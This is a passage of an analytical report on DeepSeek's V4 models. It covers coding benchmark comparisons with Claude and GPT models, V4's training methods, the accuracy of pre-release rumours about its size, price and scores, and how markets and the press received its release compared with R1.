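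V4-Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench. PortBench's answers can't be in the training data, whereas the fixes for SWE-bench's problems have been public for years. The difference between the two gaps could mean that part of V4-Pro's SWE-bench score comes from having seen similar material. It could also mean that V4-Pro is weaker at rewriting whole programs than at repairing them.

CAISI also combined results from coding, cybersecurity, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics into one scale, on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance of solving a task that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek estimated from reasoning benchmarks that V4-Pro trailed the best models by three to six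 months.

As an American government body, CAISI might like to find American models ahead, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to check that it was running V4-Pro correctly. It also found V4-Pro ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three of its mathematics tests. The overall estimate is less useful for the January claim than the two coding results, because most of the nine benchmarks behind it don't test software engineering.

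The testing company Artificial Analysis compared April's V4-Pro with Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's middle tier. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists scores of 31 for V4-Pro and 30 for Sonnet 4.6 on a general intelligence index. This isn't a coding score either, and the comparison includes no Opus model.

### How DeepSeek trained V4 to code

DeepSeek built V4 by combining specialist models, one of them for coding. It trained each specialist from V4's base model, first on good examples in its area and then with the reinforcement learning method used for R1.

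Coding suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check many answers by running them. Suppose the specialist writes eight fixes for the same bug, and two of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the two fixes above that average more likely and the six below it less likely. To run the attempts safely, DeepSeek built a system of isolated virtual computers. *DeepSeek-V4* says the system can handle hundreds of thousands of them at once.

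For tasks that tests can't score, such as writing a clear explanation, DeepSeek had the model grade answers using a written scoring guide. It trained the model's grading along with its other skills.

The last stage, in which the final model learns from more than ten specialists while writing its own answers, is called on-policy distillation. With *π*<sub>θ</sub> for the final model's probabilities and *π*<sub>E</sub> for a specialist's, training tries to reduce this quantity:

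$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here *w* is the weight given to each specialist, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the final model is writing a loop and has to choose between "less than" and "less than or equal to". It gives each a probability of 0.5, but the coding specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The difference is:

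$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

If training moves the final model to 0.8 and 0.2, the difference falls to about 0.04. The final model thus gets feedback on exactly where its program was likely to go wrong, while reinforcement learning would indicate only whether the whole program had passed.

Training on its own answers also teaches the model to recover from its mistakes. If it only learned to copy the specialist's finished programs, its training would rarely include the kind of half-wrong code it tends to write.

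DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a single stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4, it replaced that stage with distillation, which it says mostly avoids the performance loss that often occurs when developers train one model on everything at once or merge the parameters of several models.

Much of V4's coding ability seems to come from these later stages. Before them, V4-Pro's base model had improved unevenly on V3.2's. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, the score rose from 62.8% to 76.8%. On BigCodeBench, whose more practical tasks combine functions from several code libraries, it fell from 63.9% to 59.2%. *DeepSeek V4 Benchmarks* suggests that the mix of training data might explain the drop, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

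### The official version of August

V4-Pro-0813 kept the structure of the April preview but was much better at coding. The biggest improvement was on DeepSWE, which 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版来了！对打Fable 5* (2026) describes as a test of long, complex software engineering work. The April preview scored only 12.8% on DeepSWE, despite scoring 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while the new version scored 62.7% on DeepSWE.

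DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro-0813 compares it with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newer models. NL2Repo requires a model to build a whole software project from a written description. The two DSBench tests are DeepSeek's own. One covers full-stack development, which includes both the user interface and the server code, and the other has difficult problems for coding agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a revision of version 2.0.

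| Benchmark (%) | April preview | V4-Pro-0813 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 12.8 | 62.7 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| DSBench-FullStack | 41.8 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| DSBench-Hard | 31.1 | 67.2 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| NL2Repo | 38.5 | 61.5 | 69.7 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 85.0 | 88.0 |

On these numbers, V4-Pro-0813 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 and a little behind Fable 5. The model card has no scores for any OpenAI model, so it doesn't support a claim about GPT.

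The Terminal-Bench score got the most attention. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeekV4 Pro深夜惊艳登场，与全球最强仅差0.1* (2026) put the 0.1-point gap in its headline and called Fable 5 the strongest model in the world. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, one task is worth 1.1 points, so the two models were level. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 in the same comparison, with 88.3%.

The independent testing company Vals AI reports that V4-Pro-0813 scored 54.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 33 points below DeepSeek's figure. Vals AI ran every task three times. Both companies used the highest reasoning effort, but DeepSeek used its own agent software, DeepSeek Harness, which may suit the model better.

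One possible cause is how the agent software passes on command results. DeepSeek had warned in April that some agent programs, including Terminus, send these results as if they were messages from the user. V4 keeps its earlier reasoning only when it detects that it is using tools, so with these programs it may lose that reasoning at every step. This could matter a lot in a long task, but it is only a guess that this happened in Vals AI's test.

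V4-Pro-0813 scored 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified, second to Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% when Vals AI published the result, but it ranked 33rd of 52 on another coding benchmark. Scores near 100% leave little room for SWE-bench Verified to distinguish between models, while the harder DeepSWE still shows clear gaps.

### Which readings of the January claim hold

The claim is most likely to be true of contest problems. Even the smaller V4-Flash scored higher than Opus 4.6 on LiveCodeBench in April, and DeepSeek rated its reasoning on a par with GPT-5.2's. V4-Pro may not have been finished in January, but a small version of V4 reportedly already existed, so DeepSeek's employees could have seen it beat Claude on such problems, and perhaps GPT too.

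The claim would also hold if "Claude" meant Sonnet 4.5, although the evidence for that comes from only 30 tasks. There is no good evidence that V4 was better than Opus 4.5 at real software work. The released model, which had three more months of development, was at best equal to Opus 4.5.

V4-Pro beat the models that developers could choose from in April only in coding contests and on Terminal-Bench, where it beat only Opus 4.6, by about two tasks. The headlines that said V4 beat Claude and GPT at coding in general were wrong about the April release. The two sources may still have accurately described a test they knew about, because they never said which models V4 had beaten or at what.

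## Specifications and scores that circulated without a named source

The January report gave no parameter count, price or benchmark score for V4. Neither did *Next-generation AI model targets coding dominance*, a long blog post from the same day. Twelve days later, TokenRing's *The DeepSeek Shock* (2026), a promotional article by an AI software company, gave a size, a score and a cost comparison, all without a source.

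Much of what followed was also company marketing. Introl, which installs graphics chips in data centres, published two articles before the expected February release. *DeepSeek V4 Targets Coding Dominance with Mid-February Launch* predicted more than 700 billion parameters but gave no definite coding score. *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance* gave figures of one trillion parameters and a coding score above 80%.

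Six claims were especially common:

| Claim | Earliest traceable source | Kind of evidence | Released V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion active | TokenRing, 21 January | None given | Pro: 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active. Flash: 284 billion, 13 billion active |
| $0.27 per million input tokens | Introl, undated | Probably V3's price | Pro: $1.74. Flash: $0.14 |
| 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified | Deleted Reddit post and a post on X, February | Screenshot, probably fake | Pro: 80.6% (DeepSeek), 74% (CAISI) |
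| Generates images and video | Financial Times, 28 February | Unnamed people | Text only |
| Runs on two RTX 4090 cards or one RTX 5090 | Introl, January | Footnote to an article that does not support it | Pro: no. Flash: only if compressed and mostly in ordinary memory |
| Context of a million tokens | TokenRing, 21 January | None given | 1 million |

### How a trillion parameters became a fact

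TokenRing attributed its information to "technical disclosures and leaked benchmark data" but did not link to them or say where they had appeared. It wrote that V4 had a trillion parameters and used about 32 billion of them per token.

Some sentences in Introl's trillion-parameter article match TokenRing's almost word for word. Both call V4 a "technical marvel" of sparse architecture, and both credit a "Top-16" method of choosing experts with giving it the knowledge of a "titan-class system". Introl's article has no date, so it is unclear which copied the other, or whether both copied a third page. Either way, the two articles can't count as independent evidence.

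Introl also put the numbers in a table beside GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made them look like published specifications. It wrote that DeepSeek had already released V4's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, but DeepSeek released them months later, under the MIT licence.

The same article gets numbers wrong that anyone could check. Only one of the four rows in its table of results from the mHC paper matches the paper. For example, the table lists 71.2% for the ordinary model on school mathematics, where the paper has 46.7%. The article also lists a 6.7% increase in training time for Engram, which is the figure for mHC.

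Later pages made the claim sound better established:

- On 3 March, *Trillion-Parameter Model, But Only 32B Active* credited the 32 billion to "reports" and called it "the real number".
- Noqta's *DeepSeek V4 Launches with 1 Trillion Parameters, Challenging Western AI Dominance* announced that DeepSeek had "officially launched" V4 ahead of China's annual parliamentary meetings in March, with the same two numbers.
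- HackerMouse (2026) announced the launch again on 7 April, though it marked the 32 billion as an estimate.
- On 11 April, Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* (2026) correctly treated V4 as unreleased, but passed on "roughly 1 trillion" parameters and widened the active number to 32–37 billion. V3 has 37 billion.

Anyone searching for V4's size in April would have found many pages that agreed, even though none of these had added any evidence.

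The figure of one trillion parameters had one better source, the South China Morning Post, which gave it when correctly reporting that the flagship would miss the Lunar New Year. But V4-Pro has 60% more parameters than that, and it uses about 50% more per token than TokenRing claimed. A trillion was also an easy guess for the successor to a model with 671 billion parameters.

Other guesses were closer to V3's size. HYPERPC, a computer seller, gave about 600 billion parameters without a source. Gaga assumed 671 billion if V4 followed V3's design, but also suggested 200 billion because the model in DeepSeek's app had become faster in February. The lower guess is not far from V4-Flash's 284 billion, but speed depends on active parameters, chips and the number of users, so it isn't enough to determine a model's total size.

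### An old price presented as a leak

Introl's trillion-parameter article priced V4 at $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. The same page listed $0.27 as V3's current input price, so the writer probably assumed that V4 would cost the same.

In late February Kilo, which makes a coding tool, published an article meant to separate rumours from facts. Kilo wrote that "leaks" suggested a price of around $0.27. GMI Cloud, which rents out computing power, said it had projected V4's price from V3.2's, at $0.28 for input and $0.42 for output.

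Willison compared the real prices with those of rival models on release day. All are in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| V4-Pro | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | 30.00 |

Compared with the input price in the supposed leak, V4-Pro's was more than six times as high and V4-Flash's was about half. In Willison's comparison, Flash was the cheapest small model and Pro the cheapest large one. People who expected V4 to be cheap were therefore right, and DeepSeek's earlier prices had given them good reason.

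TokenRing's claim that V4 would be 10 to 40 times cheaper than Western models did not hold for V4 Pro. Opus 4.7 cost about three times as much as Pro for input and seven times as much for output. V4 Flash was 36 times cheaper than Opus 4.7 for input, but Flash competes with smaller models.

One Introl article overstated the prices of V4's rivals, which made the expected price gap look bigger. It gave an input price of $15 for both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, while Introl's other article gave $1.75 and $5. If V4 cost $0.27, Opus 4.5 would have cost about 56 times as much according to the first article and about 19 times as much according to the other.

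The difference matters for a budget. GMI Cloud considered an agent that handles a million tokens a day, a third of them input and the rest output. GPT-5.2 would cost $9.92 a day and the projected V4 only $0.37, a saving of 96%. At V4-Pro's launch price, the cost is:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1.74+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 3.48=2.90$$

That still saves 71%, but the bill is nearly eight times the projection. By 13 August, Pro's price had fallen to a quarter of its April level, at $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, according to Jerry (2026) in *DeepSeek V4 Rumors vs Reality*.

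### The leaked SWE-bench scores

Several scores for V4 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, circulated before anyone outside DeepSeek could run the model. TokenRing wrote on 21 January that V4 had "reportedly" solved more than 80% of the tasks. Introl then attributed this score to DeepSeek's internal testing, although The Information's sources had given no score.

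Another score, 80.9%, seems to have come from a mix-up. An engineer at the coding company Verdent described receiving a Discord screenshot with the claim that V4 beat Claude "at 80.9%". That was Claude Opus 4.5's own score, which articles such as Introl's had named as the one V4 would need to beat.

The most precise number, 83.7%, came from a screenshot that spread on X in mid-February. Kilo traced it to a deleted Reddit post and an X post by @bridgemindai. BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* summarises the objections that followed.

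The screenshot also gave V4 99.4% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Critics pointed out that the official scoring used 120 answers, so the two highest possible scores were 100% and 99.2% (119 out of 120). This isn't quite conclusive, because a different number of attempts could produce 99.4%. The competition has 30 problems a year, so 16 attempts at each would make 480 answers, and 477 correct ones would round to 99.4%.

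SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a single run can score 83.6% or 83.8%, but not 83.7%. But a single run can't produce Opus 4.5's 80.9% either, so that score is presumably an average over several runs.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, raised a stronger objection. The screenshot included a score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test with restricted access, and Sevilla denied that V4 had been tested on it. If that score was invented, there is little reason to trust the others.

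The 83.7% figure continued to circulate anyway. On 19 April, five days before the release, Overchat AI's *DeepSeek 4* (2026) dated the leak to 1 April, at least a month after Kilo had written about it. Overchat AI warned that the leak was probably partly fabricated but called 83.7% the most plausible number in it, noting that several secondary sources had repeated that number. Those sources could all have copied the same screenshot.

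DeepSeek's own score for V4-Pro was 80.6%, about 15 tasks short of 83.7%. The prediction of "more than 80%" was correct on DeepSeek's figures, but not on CAISI's. It was a safe guess for a strong coding model because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were already at 80–81% in January. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 reached 80.2% in February.

### Images and video

The claim about images had better sources than the others. According to Taibo's *It is reported that DeepSeek will release a V4 multimodal model* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 28 February that V4 would generate text, images and video. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also expected the release that week.

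Noqta also listed audio and described all of this as part of a model that DeepSeek had already launched. AI Tool Briefing's *DeepSeek V4 Review 2026*, which was online by 2 April, gave the model 4.5 stars out of 5 and listed text, images, video and audio. Its writer claimed to have spent time with "preview builds".

GMI Cloud expected image abilities for a different reason. A supposed leak of a smaller V4 showed that it could draw in SVG, a format that describes a picture as lines and shapes. Kilo mentioned a game controller drawn in 54 lines of code. But SVG is text, so a model can write it without being able to process images. On release day, Willison asked both V4 models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, and both produced one.

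V4 could not read or generate images in April, and NVIDIA lists text as its only input. The Financial Times' sources may still have known of a real plan, since DeepSeek had reportedly put off work on generating images.

On 21 August DeepSeek released V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental model for developers. Caixin's *DeepSeek Enters the Multimodal AI Race with Experimental Vision Model* (2026) says it is for "visual understanding", so it interprets images, whereas the Financial Times had reported that V4 would create them. Jerry reports that DeepSeek redirected requests for this model to V4.1-Flash from 10 September.

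### Consumer graphics cards

Introl's January article claimed that a model of "GPT-5 class" could run on gaming graphics cards, either two Nvidia RTX 4090s or one RTX 5090. The footnote for this claim cites Wolfenstein, who expected developers to be able to run V4 locally but mentioned no consumer graphics card.

Simple arithmetic rules the claim out for a model with a trillion parameters. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so two have 48 GB. This leaves less than half a bit for each parameter:

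$$\frac{48\times 8\text{ billion bits}}{1{,}000\text{ billion parameters}}\approx 0.38\text{ bits}$$

The mistake probably came from counting only the active parameters. At four bits each, 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB, which would fit on one card. Introl wrote that mixture-of-experts models in general need less graphics memory because fewer parameters are active. But the computer has to keep all the experts in memory, not only the active ones.

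Introl's other article stated in its summary that V4 "runs on dual RTX 4090s", but its hardware table listed that setup for a "distilled" version with 70 billion parameters. V4 came out only as Pro and Flash, though a distilled version had been a reasonable hope. The blog post of 9 January had reported that analysts expected DeepSeek to train small models on V4's answers, as it had done with R1.

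Gaga, Kilo, Overchat AI and AI Tool Briefing repeated the claim about the two cards, usually without mentioning a distilled version. Gaga wrote that V4 was "designed to run on consumer-grade hardware".

V4-Pro's 865 GB download is 18 times the combined memory of two RTX 4090s. Flash takes 160 GB. The smallest working version of Flash that ModemGuides' *Running DeepSeek V4-Flash Locally* found in June was 81 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory.

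A gaming computer can run Flash if it keeps most of the experts in ordinary memory, but ModemGuides reports speeds below ten tokens per second. MindStudio's *DeepSeek V4 Flash on One RTX 3090* describes the same approach with an older card. So the claim is true of Flash only if the computer has a lot of ordinary memory and the user accepts slow output.

In *Seeking Help*, a post on vLLM's forum, a user could not get V4-Flash to run on eight RTX 4090s, each modified to hold 48 GB. Their combined memory was more than twice the size of the download, but vLLM did not officially support Flash on that card.

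### Two guesses that came true

V4 has a context window of a million tokens, as TokenRing wrote three weeks before DeepSeek tested one in its app. Introl wrongly linked this number to Engram, which V4 does not use. Kilo gave a better explanation in February: DeepSeek's work on sparse attention. By then the app test had also provided direct evidence of a window that size.

The other correct prediction was that V4 would come in two versions. Geeky Gadgets reported this from "leaked details" presented by a YouTube channel, and Introl's January article listed a flagship and a "Lite" model. Someone may have had real information, since DeepSeek had reportedly shared a small V4 with outside developers by about then. But AI companies often sell a large and a small version of the same model, so it could have been a guess.

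### DeepSeek's warning about unofficial news

In its release note of 24 April, DeepSeek asked readers to "rely only on our official accounts for DeepSeek news" and said that statements from other channels did not reflect its views. It mentioned "recent attention" but no particular claim. The warning may have been as much about DeepSeek's funding as about the model. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches New AI Model as Funding Rumors Spread* (2026) noted that rumours about the funding were spreading at the time.

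Readers who followed this advice before the release would have missed some good reporting, including the accurate forecast of a late-April launch, but almost nothing useful about V4's size, price and scores. DeepSeek had not published those numbers, and most of the pages that listed them gave no sign that their writers knew more than their readers.

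## The comparison with R1, Alibaba and Moonshot

Much of the interest in V4 came from the shock R1 had caused a year earlier. In January 2026 TokenRing titled its article about the unreleased model *The DeepSeek Shock*, and in February a Reuters headline on the new Chinese models also referred to that event. V4 did not cause a similar shock when it was released. Nvidia's shares closed at a record high that day, while DeepSeek's competitors in China lost value.

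### R1's reception in 2025

DeepSeek released its app on 15 January 2025 and R1 five days later. By 27 January the app topped the free chart in Apple's US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. It gave everyone free access to a reasoning model about as good as o1, which OpenAI offered only to paying customers. It also showed users the model's reasoning, while OpenAI hid most of o1's.

That same Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of roughly $600 billion in market value according to The Next Web. Gordon (2026) writes in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices and with ‘full support’* that technology stocks as a whole were down $1 trillion at one point. Investors had assumed that the best AI models would need ever more of Nvidia's chips, but R1 seemed to show that far fewer could be enough.

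Very little of this was new on 27 January. R1 and its paper had been public for a week, and the low training cost had been public since V3's release in December. The difference was that more people had now heard of DeepSeek.

The markets recovered, and Gordon argues that R1's open weights mattered more in the long run. Several other Chinese companies began to publish their models, and even OpenAI released one, gpt-oss. Investors also returned to Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 two of DeepSeek's rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu (as Knowledge Atlas), listed in Hong Kong.

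Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are less impressed with R1 as a product, writing in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was not much use as a coding agent, because DeepSeek had no model that could reason while using tools until V3.2.

### The claims about training cost

Gordon also writes that DeepSeek claimed to have trained V3 on "just $5.6 million worth of processors". This is a common misreading. The V3 technical report counts the hours for which its chips ran and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2:

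$$2{,}788{,}000\text{ hours}\times \$2=\$5{,}576{,}000$$

The result is the cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. It is too small to be the purchase price of the 2,048 chips, which would work out to about $2,700 each when an H800 sold for tens of thousands of dollars. It also leaves out earlier research and experiments, according to the report. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

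Much of the coverage then applied the number to R1. For example, The Next Web describes the claim as matching OpenAI's best reasoning model for less than $6 million, and notes that some analysts disputed the figure. DeepSeek did not give a cost for R1 until September 2025, when the Nature version of its paper put the extra training at $294,000. Adding V3's cost brings the total to about $5.9 million, so the claim happens to be right for the two final runs together, but it is wrong as an estimate of what another company would have to spend to reach the same point.

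DeepSeek's accounting method also gives a modest cost for V4. V4-Pro's main training run took about three times as much computation as V3's, so it would cost around $16 million on the same chips at the same rental price.

### Alibaba's and Moonshot's January models

Alibaba and Moonshot both released strong models in the last week of January 2026, while V4 was still a rumour.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 26 January. The model has more than a trillion parameters, and Alibaba did not publish its weights. A day later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. Unlike V4, it can interpret images.

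On SWE-bench Verified, Alibaba reported 75.3% for its model and Moonshot reported 76.8%, both below Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. V4-Pro's 80.6% was clearly better than Alibaba's and Moonshot's results, but it came three months later, in April.

Kimi K2.5 is the same size that TokenRing gave for V4 on 21 January. Moonshot's K2 already had those dimensions in July 2025. TokenRing may have taken the numbers from K2 or guessed that DeepSeek would build something similar.

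The press tended to present Chinese companies as racing to meet a deadline and compete with DeepSeek. The Decoder reported in its headline that the companies were rushing to ship before Lunar New Year, and Reuters compared the season's releases with the "DeepSeek shock" in a February article. The press was thus judging other companies' models against V4 when nobody outside DeepSeek could test it. V4 probably doesn't explain much about the rivals' timing, since training a large model takes months and The Information's article was less than three weeks old.

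### The Lunar New Year window

The main argument for releasing V4 before the Lunar New Year was that the timing had worked for R1. In 2025 the holiday fell on 29 January, nine days after R1's release and two days after Nvidia's shares fell. Hundreds of millions of people in China then had a week off work and time to try an app their relatives were talking about. Chinese technology companies treat the holiday as a chance to win users, and in 2026 several gave away large sums of money through their AI apps.

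This is a good reason to release a chatbot before the holiday, but a weaker one for a coding model. Most professional programmers in China are off work that week, and those elsewhere have no particular reason to care about the date.

Other companies did release models in this window. Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February, the day DeepSeek's app got its longer context window. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes GLM-5 in a timeline of key open models. MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve.

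The newsletter article *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that GLM-5 ranked first among open models in Code Arena, where people compare code from two models without knowing which model wrote which. Its rating of 1449 was a negligible two points above Kimi K2.5's and far below Claude Opus 4.6's 1567. In a simulation of running a vending-machine business, GLM-5 finished with $4,432 and Kimi K2.5 with $1,198.

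None of these releases affected American shares nearly as much as R1 did. The date alone was evidently not enough to produce that effect. DeepSeek probably lost less by missing the date than the January coverage implied, although it did lose the chance to be compared with weaker models.

### Share prices after V4's release

American investors showed no sign of alarm on 24 April. The S&P 500 rose 0.8% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.6%, both to records (Choe, 2026, *Intel’s blowout quarter just sparked its best day since 1987*). Nvidia gained 4.32% and closed with a market value of $5.061 trillion (Financial News, 2026, *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap*). The company's value rose by about $210 billion that day, more than a third of what it had lost on 27 January 2025.

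Both articles attribute the rise to Intel, whose shares jumped 23.6% after unexpectedly good results, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed V4. Without those results Nvidia's shares might have fallen slightly, but a shock on the scale of 2025 would still have been visible.

One day is also a short time in which to judge the market's reaction, because the reaction to R1 took a week. After the weekend, Reuters' *DeepSeek’s new AI model fails to spark market rally* (2026) still described the response as subdued, and share prices in South Korea and Taiwan reached new highs that Monday.

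The reaction in Hong Kong was much stronger:

| Company | Business | Change on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong | Makes chips | Up more than 13% |
| SMIC | Makes chips, including Huawei's AI chips | Up 9–10% |
| MiniMax | Develops AI models | Down more than 9% |
| Zhipu | Develops AI models | Down 8–9% |

The ranges come from small differences between Gordon's figures and those in Oninvest's *DeepSeek has released a new "competitor to ChatGPT and Claude"*, which cites Bloomberg. Bloomberg attributed the chipmakers' share moves to investors expecting more demand for Chinese AI hardware, since V4 could run on Huawei's chips.

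MiniMax fell about another 10% on the following Monday, after DeepSeek announced discounts, according to Invezz's *DeepSeek price slash fuels competition, hits Zhipu, Minimax* (2026). Its loss over the two days was about 18%. This was a small part of most early investors' gains. Gordon puts MiniMax's shares at 370% above their January offer price and Zhipu's at 700% above.

J.P. Morgan thought the sellers were mistaken. In a 26 April research note described by Longport, the bank called V4 good for the whole Chinese industry. Because Huawei's chips could run V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the bank expected every developer's costs to fall as more of those chips became available. This seems right about costs in general, but MiniMax and Zhipu would also have to cut their prices if DeepSeek did.

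### V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index averages the results of ten tests, including tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4-Pro 52 points at its highest reasoning effort, ten more than V3.2. This put V4-Pro second among open models, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. V4-Flash scored 47.

Artificial Analysis also ran GDPval-AA, in which models carry out office work such as writing reports, and rated the results in a similar way to chess players:

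| | V4-Pro | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 754 billion |
| Intelligence Index | 52 | 54 | 51 |
| GDPval-AA | 1554 | 1484 | 1535 |

V4-Pro was rated higher than Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on office work. If the ratings work like chess ratings, its 70-point lead over Kimi K2.6 means that judges would prefer its work about 60% of the time. They would prefer it to GLM-5.1's 53% of the time, which is close to a tie. Artificial Analysis also found that V4-Pro showed more knowledge than V3.2 but made up answers more often.

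The three models were therefore close, although V4-Pro was by far the largest. GLM-5.1 scored within a point of it on the Intelligence Index with less than half as many parameters. V4-Pro also wasn't much cheaper than its Chinese rivals. Gordon gives prices of $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and $4 for Kimi.

The timing of V4-Pro's release also hurt its ranking. DeepSeek released V4 only days after K2.6 came out. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reports that GLM-5.1 was the next-best open model when K2.6 was released. If V4-Pro had come out a week earlier, it would have ranked first among open models by one point.

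V4-Pro lost second place within days. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from 30 April, lists Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, as tied at 54 points, with V4-Pro third. Among closed models, GPT-5.5 had 60 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57.

The delay from January made a bigger difference. In January, GPT-5.2 led the index with 51 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 49. If DeepSeek had been able to release the April version of V4-Pro then, it would have been at the top of the index, closed models included.

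### DeepSeek's estimate of the gap

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes V4-Pro's reasoning as better than that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but slightly worse than that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concludes that DeepSeek trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The two models that V4-Pro surpassed had come out in November and December, four to five months before it.

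The Next Web found it unusual for a company to publish such an estimate, and thought it was either very honest or a way to lower expectations before outsiders ran their own tests. The estimate covers only reasoning. CAISI used a wider set of tests and estimated the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek's comparison does not include GPT-5.5, which came out in the same week as V4.

R1 had been about as far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on a common scale. For R1 the gap is 130 days, or just over four months, counted from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1.

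The two estimates use different tests, so they can't show whether V4 was slightly closer to the best models than R1 or slightly further away. But DeepSeek had not fallen far behind the Americans, so that doesn't explain V4's cooler reception. A four-month gap was astonishing in 2025 because most people had assumed it was much larger.

### Why V4 caused less of a shock

The analysts Reuters interviewed mostly thought investors had already adjusted. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said share prices now took into account that new competitors would appear. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors said the "wow factor" had come the year before.

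This is probably the main reason. Investors had also known since January that DeepSeek was planning a strong and probably cheap model, so anyone worried about it had more than three months to sell. Still, that explanation is hard to test, because analysts can say after any quiet day that the news was "priced in". The falls in MiniMax's and Zhipu's shares show that V4 did contain some news for investors, but it concerned competition between Chinese companies.

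Competition from other Chinese companies was the other big change since R1. Reuters notes that in 2025 DeepSeek seemed to leap ahead of its Chinese peers, whereas V4-Pro joined a group of similar models. The analyst Ivan Su told CNBC, according to Oninvest, that this kind of domestic competition hadn't existed when R1 came out. The competition explains why V4 attracted less attention than R1, but not why American shares held up, since several cheap and capable Chinese models should worry OpenAI's investors more than one would.

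Chip shares may have held up because investors had changed their minds about what efficient models mean for Nvidia. In January 2025 many concluded that better software would reduce the demand for chips. By April 2026, as Gordon notes, processors were scarce, and OpenAI and Anthropic were raising prices and limiting use to cope with demand. DeepSeek blamed a lack of computing power for V4-Pro's price. During such a shortage, companies can use a model that needs fewer chips per answer mostly to serve more requests, rather than to buy fewer chips.

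The old worry hasn't gone away completely. On 11 September, the day after DeepSeek announced that V4.1-Flash needed much less high-bandwidth memory, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix, which make that memory, fell more than 3% during trading. *#deepseek 新聞*, a running list of DeepSeek news on the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網, links the fall to DeepSeek but also to fears of higher American interest rates.

V4 also offered ordinary users less than R1 had. R1 was the first free reasoning model that many people had tried. V4's main improvements were for programmers and companies with long documents, and people already had the app.

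### Press reception and adoption

Reviewers generally liked V4. Willison called it almost on the frontier for "a fraction of the price", and Gordon thought its prices would raise questions about how well OpenAI and Anthropic could defend their position. But few treated it as a turning point. Lambert's timeline, from a lecture at Harvard in October, includes DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 but not V4. It also leaves out Kimi K2.6, and its entries for 2026 are three GLM models and Kimi K3.

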